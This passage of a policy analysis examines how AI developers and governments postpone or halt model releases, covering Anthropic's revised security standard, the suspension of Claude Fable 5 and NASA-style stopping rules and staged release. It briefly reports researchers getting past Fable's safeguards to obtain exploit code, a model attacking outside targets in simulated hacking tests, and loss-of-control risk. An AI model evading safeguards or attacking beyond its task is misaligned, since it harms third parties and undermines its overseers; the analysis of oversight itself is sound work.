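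Pauses also continued after the pledge ended. In April, version 3.1 of the policy made it clearer that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company paused general releases in November. But outsiders no longer had a rule they could use to predict a pause, or to complain if none came.

### The security standard and Claude Opus 4

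On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security requirements. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. It did so at a developer event whose date was already public, although it had not promised that model for that day.

The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a government's influence. The revised text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a government had compromised. Anthropic counted employees with access to the systems that process the weights as sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required protection against theft by the staff who could most easily commit it.

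Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

The change came just before a launch and made the standard easier to meet, which fits Greenblatt's explanation. But Anthropic has not shown whether its security would have met the earlier wording. If it would have, the edit did not affect the launch date; otherwise, without the edit, Anthropic would have had to postpone Opus 4, use the policy's exception for temporary measures, or admit that it was breaking a rule.

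A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic was applying the standard for the first time. People often discover that a rule is unclear or impractical only when they have to follow it, so a correction shortly before first use is not surprising. Protecting weights from an employee who needs them for work is also very hard. But Anthropic had published the ASL-3 requirements long before May 2025, and a security team could have noticed this problem even with no launch approaching.

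The immediate danger was probably small. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them because it could not rule out the need. The narrower standard stayed in place after the launch, so it mattered more for later, more capable models.

Two other changes show how hard these cases are to interpret. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months. The extension loosened a rule the company had already broken, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse and argued that rushing tests made them worse. On 26 May 2026, 14 days before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording matched the danger more closely.

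Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and launches models often, so some revisions would come shortly before a launch by chance. The May 2025 edit is better evidence because it clearly weakened a requirement that the next model had to meet. It shows that a requirement can change just before a launch, but not whether the launch was the reason.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

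The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a major model launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns, even if executives want to go ahead. OpenAI described this power in September 2024, when it said the committee would oversee major launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's power grew in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those commitments, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

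There appears to be no public record of the committee using this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. In the 2024 dispute over o1, two committee members defended OpenAI's testing. Press accounts mostly credit the company's researchers with the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

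The lack of a record could mean that the committee has never disagreed with the executives strongly enough to stop them. It could also mean that executives fix problems beforehand because they expect the committee to object, or that the committee has delayed an unannounced model without outsiders knowing. The committee also depends on OpenAI to tell it about problems. Receiving a near-complete safety report two days before a launch, rather than a month earlier, doesn't reduce a director's authority but leaves much less chance to use it well.

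### Claude Fable 5 and the export-control order

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. The next day, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. On Friday 12 June, the government took very similar action, but through export controls, which restrict the supply of American technology to foreigners.

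Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to a company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Willison ran a program that sent Fable a message every minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

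The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If it had already been verifying its customers' identities, it might have been able to keep serving many of them. Its other models continued to run, and most customers had used Fable for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it the way people depended on GPT-4o.

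Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All of those it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal prevented almost no harm.

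This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, judged both the company's old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government has not published a comparable explanation of why it considered the flaw urgent.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that day, which said the talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic removed it.

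By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would handle it instead. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and some customers complained that the restored model was worse.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release
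- to tell them quickly about serious ways round those safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

It is unclear which of these measures the government required. DeepLearning.AI describes the new filter as part of an agreement, while Anthropic presents the four commitments as partly existing work and partly its own proposals. The first commitment matters most for future launches, because officials who see a model early can object before customers have it.

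DeepLearning.AI calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. It was the first worldwide suspension, but in 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

The case shows that a government can stop a hosted model the same evening it decides to. It gives less reason to expect that a government would decide well. Officials do not lose sales when they withdraw a model, but the public may blame them for an attack they failed to prevent, so they may act on weaker evidence than a developer would and raise more false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted during the suspension that nobody had settled who should make such a decision or what evidence should be enough.

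### What existing laws allow

Earlier in June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models* notes that the order asks developers to give the government access voluntarily and doesn't require approval for a release. The other main measures differ widely in what they let a government do.

| Measure | Position at the end of November 2026 | Power over a release | Penalty |
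|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for the largest general-purpose models | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No power to block, but developers must publish safety information | Up to $1 million per violation |
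| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No power to block, but developers must publish safety information | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed by Trump and six companies in September 2026 | None | None |

The EU has the strongest formal power of the four. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need the Commission's permission to launch. The Commission can intervene when it has well-supported concerns about a serious risk across the EU. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed a separate code of practice, which commits developers to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable and to send the Commission a report on it.

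California's law can make a company's safety promises legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain any important change within 30 days. An unannounced change shortly before a launch would therefore be riskier now than in May 2025.

Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a violation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that this gives the state one account of the company's safety rules while a different policy guides its decisions. Anthropic says that the law defines catastrophic risk differently and that it wants to keep its main policy focused on the gravest dangers.

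The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law much more like California's.

A $1 million penalty would rarely change a developer's decision by itself, since the six-week delay in the earlier example cost Anthropic about $390 million in sales. The European maximum would be $1.8 billion for a company with a yearly turnover of $60 billion. If the company weighed only that fine against $390 million in lost sales, it would do better to wait if it thought a fine of that size was more than about 22% likely. It would also have to consider losing the European market if the Commission ordered a withdrawal.

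The White House Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it. He also argued, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary promises.

US courts may also be able to restrict AI developers using powers that predate AI legislation, so a state doesn't necessarily need an AI-specific law to ask for such an order. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, though the judge may refuse.

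### Who could halt a release under Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic put forward three versions of a government power to stop a model in 2026, and they differ in important ways.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| June framework | The government, after an outside assessment | Unacceptable risk from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or AI research that speeds these up |
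| October draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the request of the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| November essay | The government, possibly through a federal AI centre | Capabilities beyond a set limit without matching safeguards |

The June framework was already stronger than OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Amodei compared his own plan to US government regulation of aircraft, and wanted limits on the power to block releases so that it would not be used for political favouritism.

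The October draft became public through a leak to Politico. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, was no longer a separate ground. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, and only the department could then ask a judge to act.

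The draft went further than earlier proposals by letting a judge stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, as well as from releasing it. Without that power, a developer could cancel a launch and still run the model across its own systems.

Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, thought the standard for stopping a model was absurdly high. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says the department would have to show in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose some of their power to stop dangerous models themselves.

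The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from California's law, which uses them to define the risks a company has to assess and report. They are a much more demanding test when used to stop a release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed caused close to that much harm. The word "imminent" adds another difficulty. If evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths, but a judge could reasonably decide that an attack with a 98% chance of not happening is not imminent.

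Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse. He compared the draft to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said Anthropic was still revising the text. thezvi answered that the harm from a workplace accident is limited in a way that the harm from losing control of an AI system might not be. He would let officials stop the model first and let the developer challenge them in court afterwards.

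Recent events gave reason for caution about officials. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon work in February, and in June it withdrew Fable on evidence that the company considered weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft fairly reasonable but too weak. He said a narrower emergency power might make sense for someone who feared that a president would use it against a company he disliked. Bullock preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members that would give the government more authority to halt a model and to write detailed rules.

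It is also uncertain whether the draft would have prevented the Fable order. CNA reports that the draft would bar every other federal department from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the government could have bypassed the judge by doing what it did in June.

Amodei's November essay changes the grounds for a halt more than who could order one. Under the October draft, the government has to show that a catastrophe is close. In November, Amodei suggested that the government could block training or deployment once a model passed a capability limit without enough protection, even if nobody could show that a disaster was coming. This standard is closer to the rule Challenger's engineers expected, under which the people who wanted to launch had to show it was safe.

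According to Johnson, Amodei proposed that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was justified. He also considered limiting how much computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred a rule tied to safeguards because it would reward companies for building them. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to improve later ones. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

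The essay only outlines its proposal, whose effect would depend on the capability limits and on who judged the safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably make such judgments one model at a time, because scientists don't know how to determine what a model might later do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a complete ban on AI that surpasses human abilities.

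Bullock liked much of the essay but did not expect Anthropic to lobby for it. The October draft was the only federal bill he knew Anthropic had supported, and it contained few of Amodei's new ideas. He suggested that someone write a bill based on the essay and ask Anthropic to publicly support or oppose it.

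## Ways to keep postponement possible

A developer can keep postponement possible by making the release date conditional, setting rules in advance for when to stop, releasing in stages, keeping a substitute available and leaving spare time before the launch. Most of the evidence for fixed stopping rules comes from NASA's rocket launches. AI developers have released models in stages since 2019 and usually have a substitute to sell. For AI, conditional dates, fixed stopping rules and time reserves are still mostly proposals, and nobody appears to have measured how much any of these practices changes a developer's decisions.

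### Naming a date after the tests, or on a condition

In the earlier illustration, $85 million of the $100 million cost of postponing in the final week came from broken promises. A developer that had promised nothing would lose only the other $15 million, so it should postpone if it thinks the harm is more than 3% likely, rather than 20%. But a developer that names no date may lose customers who would have waited for its model instead of buying a rival's.

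As a compromise, the developer can set a conditional date, for example by announcing that it will release a model on 15 June if the model passes certain hacking tests. If the model fails them, the developer can postpone the release without breaking its promise.

In 2026, NASA used a conditional date for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon. In a post of 30 January reproduced in IBTimes UK's *NASA Scrambles to Fix 'Exasperating' Leaks*, it gave 8 February as the earliest possible launch date. It would set the actual date after reviewing a practice fuelling and countdown. The rehearsal on 2 February revealed hydrogen leaks, so NASA moved the earliest date to 6 March and required a second rehearsal. This was consistent with the condition NASA had set, but Byrne (2026), in *NASA delays the launch of Artemis II lunar mission*, still treated the change as a delay. A conditional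 date gives less protection if customers and reporters remember the date but not the condition.

Finishing the tests first does not guarantee the date. The second rehearsal for Artemis II went well and NASA was confident of a March launch, but Scientific American reported that a helium problem appeared only hours later. The mission launched on 1 April.

The closest AI example is Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026). Anthropic gave no date for the general release of models as good at hacking as Mythos, and said it would first need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards it described that week, or it may have thought Fable's filters blocked enough hacking requests for the condition not to apply. Outsiders couldn't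 tell which, because Anthropic had not named a test the safeguards had to pass.

### Fixing the grounds for a hold

NASA decides before a countdown which conditions will stop it. These launch commit criteria cover the weather and the rocket's equipment. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* ruled out launching through rain, for example, or after the temperature had stayed below a set limit for 30 minutes. The limit was between 38°F and 49°F, depending on wind and humidity. If the weather team saw a hazard not on the list, the launch director decided what to do.

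Fixed limits settle the burden of proof before anyone is under pressure to launch. Challenger's engineers had to argue the night before the launch that the cold was dangerous, whereas with a temperature limit in force, someone would only have had to check the temperature.

NASA also builds pauses, called holds, into the countdown. The Artemis II countdown was scheduled to last about 50 hours, including holds of 2 hours 45 minutes, 1 hour 10 minutes, and 30 minutes. The team could use these to finish late work without changing the launch time. During the first hold, the team decided whether to start fuelling, and during the last one, the launch director asked for a final "go" or "no-go".

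The team could stop the clock at other times too, but it had fewer options as liftoff approached.

| Time left on the countdown clock | What the team could do after stopping it |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Wait for as long as the day's launch window allowed |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | Wait up to 3 minutes, or go back to 10 minutes |
| Less than 1 minute 30 seconds, before the automatic launch sequence | Go back to 10 minutes, if enough of the window remained |
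| After the automatic launch sequence began | Give up for the day |

The limits worked during the February rehearsal. When hydrogen around a fuelling connection reached 16%, the team stopped the flow and reversed it (Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch*, 2026). The leak returned later, and a computer halted the practice countdown with 5 minutes 15 seconds left (Astronomy's *NASA now targeting March 6 for Artemis 2 Moon mission*), so no manager had to choose between the leak and the schedule at that moment.

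But *NASA has a new problem to fix* reports that NASA had already raised the hydrogen limit from 4% to 16% after Artemis I, the uncrewed flight of 2022. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that test data supported the change. Changing a limit between missions at least leaves time to check the reasoning. However, hydrogen leaks had also delayed Artemis I, so NASA had a practical reason to want a looser rule. An AI developer whose last model narrowly failed a test would have a similar reason to want a looser threshold.

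### How waivers weaken the criteria

NASA can also leave a limit in place and issue a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting it. After engineers found worrying seal damage in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle's booster project, imposed a constraint on later launches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. He could do this on his own, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

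There can also be too many waivers to keep track of. Nearly 6,000 were in force when Columbia last took off in 2003, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005). Of these, 1,672 concerned flaws in critical systems, about twice as many as when Challenger was lost. A later review cut the total to about 500, and many of the waivers it removed were for parts that no longer flew. Those waivers did little direct harm, but they made the serious ones harder for managers to see.

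The Columbia investigators recommended that an independent engineering authority control the requirements and all waivers. One of them, Stephen Turcotte, told Flight International that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins". NASA adopted the idea for all its space flight programmes, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* adds that responsibility must rest with one identifiable person, because otherwise nobody is really responsible.

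Some waivers are reasonable. NASASpaceflight (2018) reports that on the first shuttle flight after Challenger, NASA waived a limit on high-altitude winds once engineers had refined their calculations. In 2006, NASA prepared a waiver before the countdown in case a fuel sensor failed. NASASpaceflight's *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure* (2006) explains that one kind of failure would lead to further checks and possibly a launch, while other kinds would end the attempt. Writing an exception before anything has failed makes it part of the rule and less likely to reflect a wish to launch.

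An AI developer could copy this system by setting a maximum failure rate before testing. For example, it could decide not to launch a model that attacks outside targets in more than 1% of simulated hacking exercises. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did so in 12% of exercises with one set of instructions, which would have failed this limit, and in 0.4% with a stricter set, which would have passed. The developer would therefore also need to choose the instructions before testing, because otherwise it could look at the results and pick the instructions the model passed with.

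The developer should also decide beforehand who can postpone the release. Research on escalation of commitment suggests choosing a person or group that did not set the launch date, for example a board committee like OpenAI's.

NASA's experience is good evidence that fixed limits can stop a launch, and that an organisation can waive them until they have little effect. It is weaker evidence about AI, because NASA can measure temperature and hydrogen much more precisely than anyone can measure a model's tendency to deceive. A strict limit based on a poor test would cause needless delays and still miss some dangerous models.

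### Releasing in stages

Staged release divides one large decision into several smaller ones, and the developer can stop after each. OpenAI first tried this with GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) announced that the company was withholding the full model because it feared malicious use, such as producing deceptive text in bulk. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters that month, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

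*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI had said at the start that it was not sure its decision was right. By August it had found no malicious use of the versions already available. It also knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, from DeepLearning.AI. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had also reproduced it. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan partly to test staged release in full.

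OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which shows that a developer can spread out a release. The release didn't test whether OpenAI would stop partway, because OpenAI found no strong reason to. OpenAI also couldn't undo any stage, because it had published the weights.

OpenAI suggested in 2019 that developers combine staged release with early access for selected partners (VentureBeat). Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

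By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone had used Mythos to find and fix 271 in its Firefox browser. Early access can therefore produce benefits while the public waits. But Anthropic said checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number found overstates how much safer the software had become.

The restrictions on Mythos also reportedly failed on the day Anthropic announced the model, when a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity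 went beyond its outside suppliers or affected its own systems.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. In June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. If each had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 39% with 50 organisations to 87% with 200. Even so, a few unauthorised users are a much smaller danger than general availability, and Anthropic could cut off their access because it had not released the weights.

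### Pressure that moves to the next stage

A limited release may only postpone the argument about a full one. Organisations outside Glasswing had good reason to ask for Mythos when they could see others using it to protect themselves. Anthropic encouraged them to expect access by writing that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it was working towards general release as quickly as it could. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' head start shrank with every month of restricted access.

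Moving the pressure to a later stage is still useful if the developer learns something before the next decision. OpenAI had about three months between most of GPT-2's stages, which is long enough to study how people use a model and change the plan. The few days between GPT-6 Astra's first stages were too short for that. A developer could also reduce the pressure by not setting a date for the next stage and stating what result would stop it.

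### Keeping a substitute ready

A developer can postpone a new model without interrupting service to customers if it keeps the old one running until the new one launches. Suppose it plans to launch the new model on 15 June and retire the old one on 1 July. If it delays the launch to 10 July, customers will have no model for nine days unless it also delays the retirement. It could avoid this by promising to retire the old model 90 days after the new one becomes generally available.

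A developer can also plan products and events that don't depend on an unreleased model. Anthropic launched Claude Security, which searches software for flaws, while it was restricting Mythos. The product uses Anthropic's public models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could buy it without waiting for Mythos. A developer can also announce an event without naming the model it hopes to present, so that it can show something else if necessary, as OpenAI could with GPT-6.1 Sol.

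Customers may refuse an older model as a substitute if a rival has just launched a much better one. The evidence that having a substitute makes developers more willing to delay is only suggestive.

### Leaving time after the last test

A time reserve is a gap between the end of planned testing and the promised release date. NASA describes the holds, or planned pauses, in its countdowns as a "cushion of time", and three holds made up about 9% of the Artemis II countdown. No AI developer appears to have published a rule setting aside comparable time. OpenAI promised more testing time after GPT-4o, but a year later testers were still complaining that they had too little.

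How much time a developer should hold in reserve depends on the kind of problem it expects. Two weeks would have covered the extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but would give testers only a 50% chance of finding the suspected flaw in the earlier example.

The reserve could also be expensive. At $2 million a day, waiting two weeks with nothing left to test would cost $28 million. The developer can avoid most of this by promising a model by 30 June instead of on 30 June. If the tests end on 16 June and find no problems, it can then launch straight away, unless it has booked a launch event for 30 June.

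Reserve time in a release schedule is easy to lose because it looks like spare time. Managers may bring the launch forward to beat a rival, or engineers may use it for late improvements that make the earlier tests less reliable. The person who can call a hold could control the reserve, so that anyone who wanted to use it for something else would have to ask them first.

### Delays that nobody can see

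If developers stopped naming dates in advance, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a delay had happened, which was Tech Trenches' complaint about Anthropic's training delay. Outside researchers found flaws in Recall before its launch, and without announced dates they would have less chance to do the same for other products.

A developer could give its planned date and launch criteria to an outside evaluator before testing begins, and let the evaluator publish them after the release. Customers would have no date to rely on, but the public could later see whether the developer had delayed the release. The evaluator would still have to check that the planned date was realistic. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may have enough access to do this, but there is no public sign that they have tried it.

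A delay can protect the public just as well if outsiders never knew the planned date, so the complaint about secret dates is mainly about whether the developer deserves credit for delaying. Secret launch criteria are a bigger problem, because a developer could ignore a failed test and launch without outsiders knowing. If it published the criteria before testing and the results afterwards, anyone could check whether the model had passed, even without knowing the planned date.
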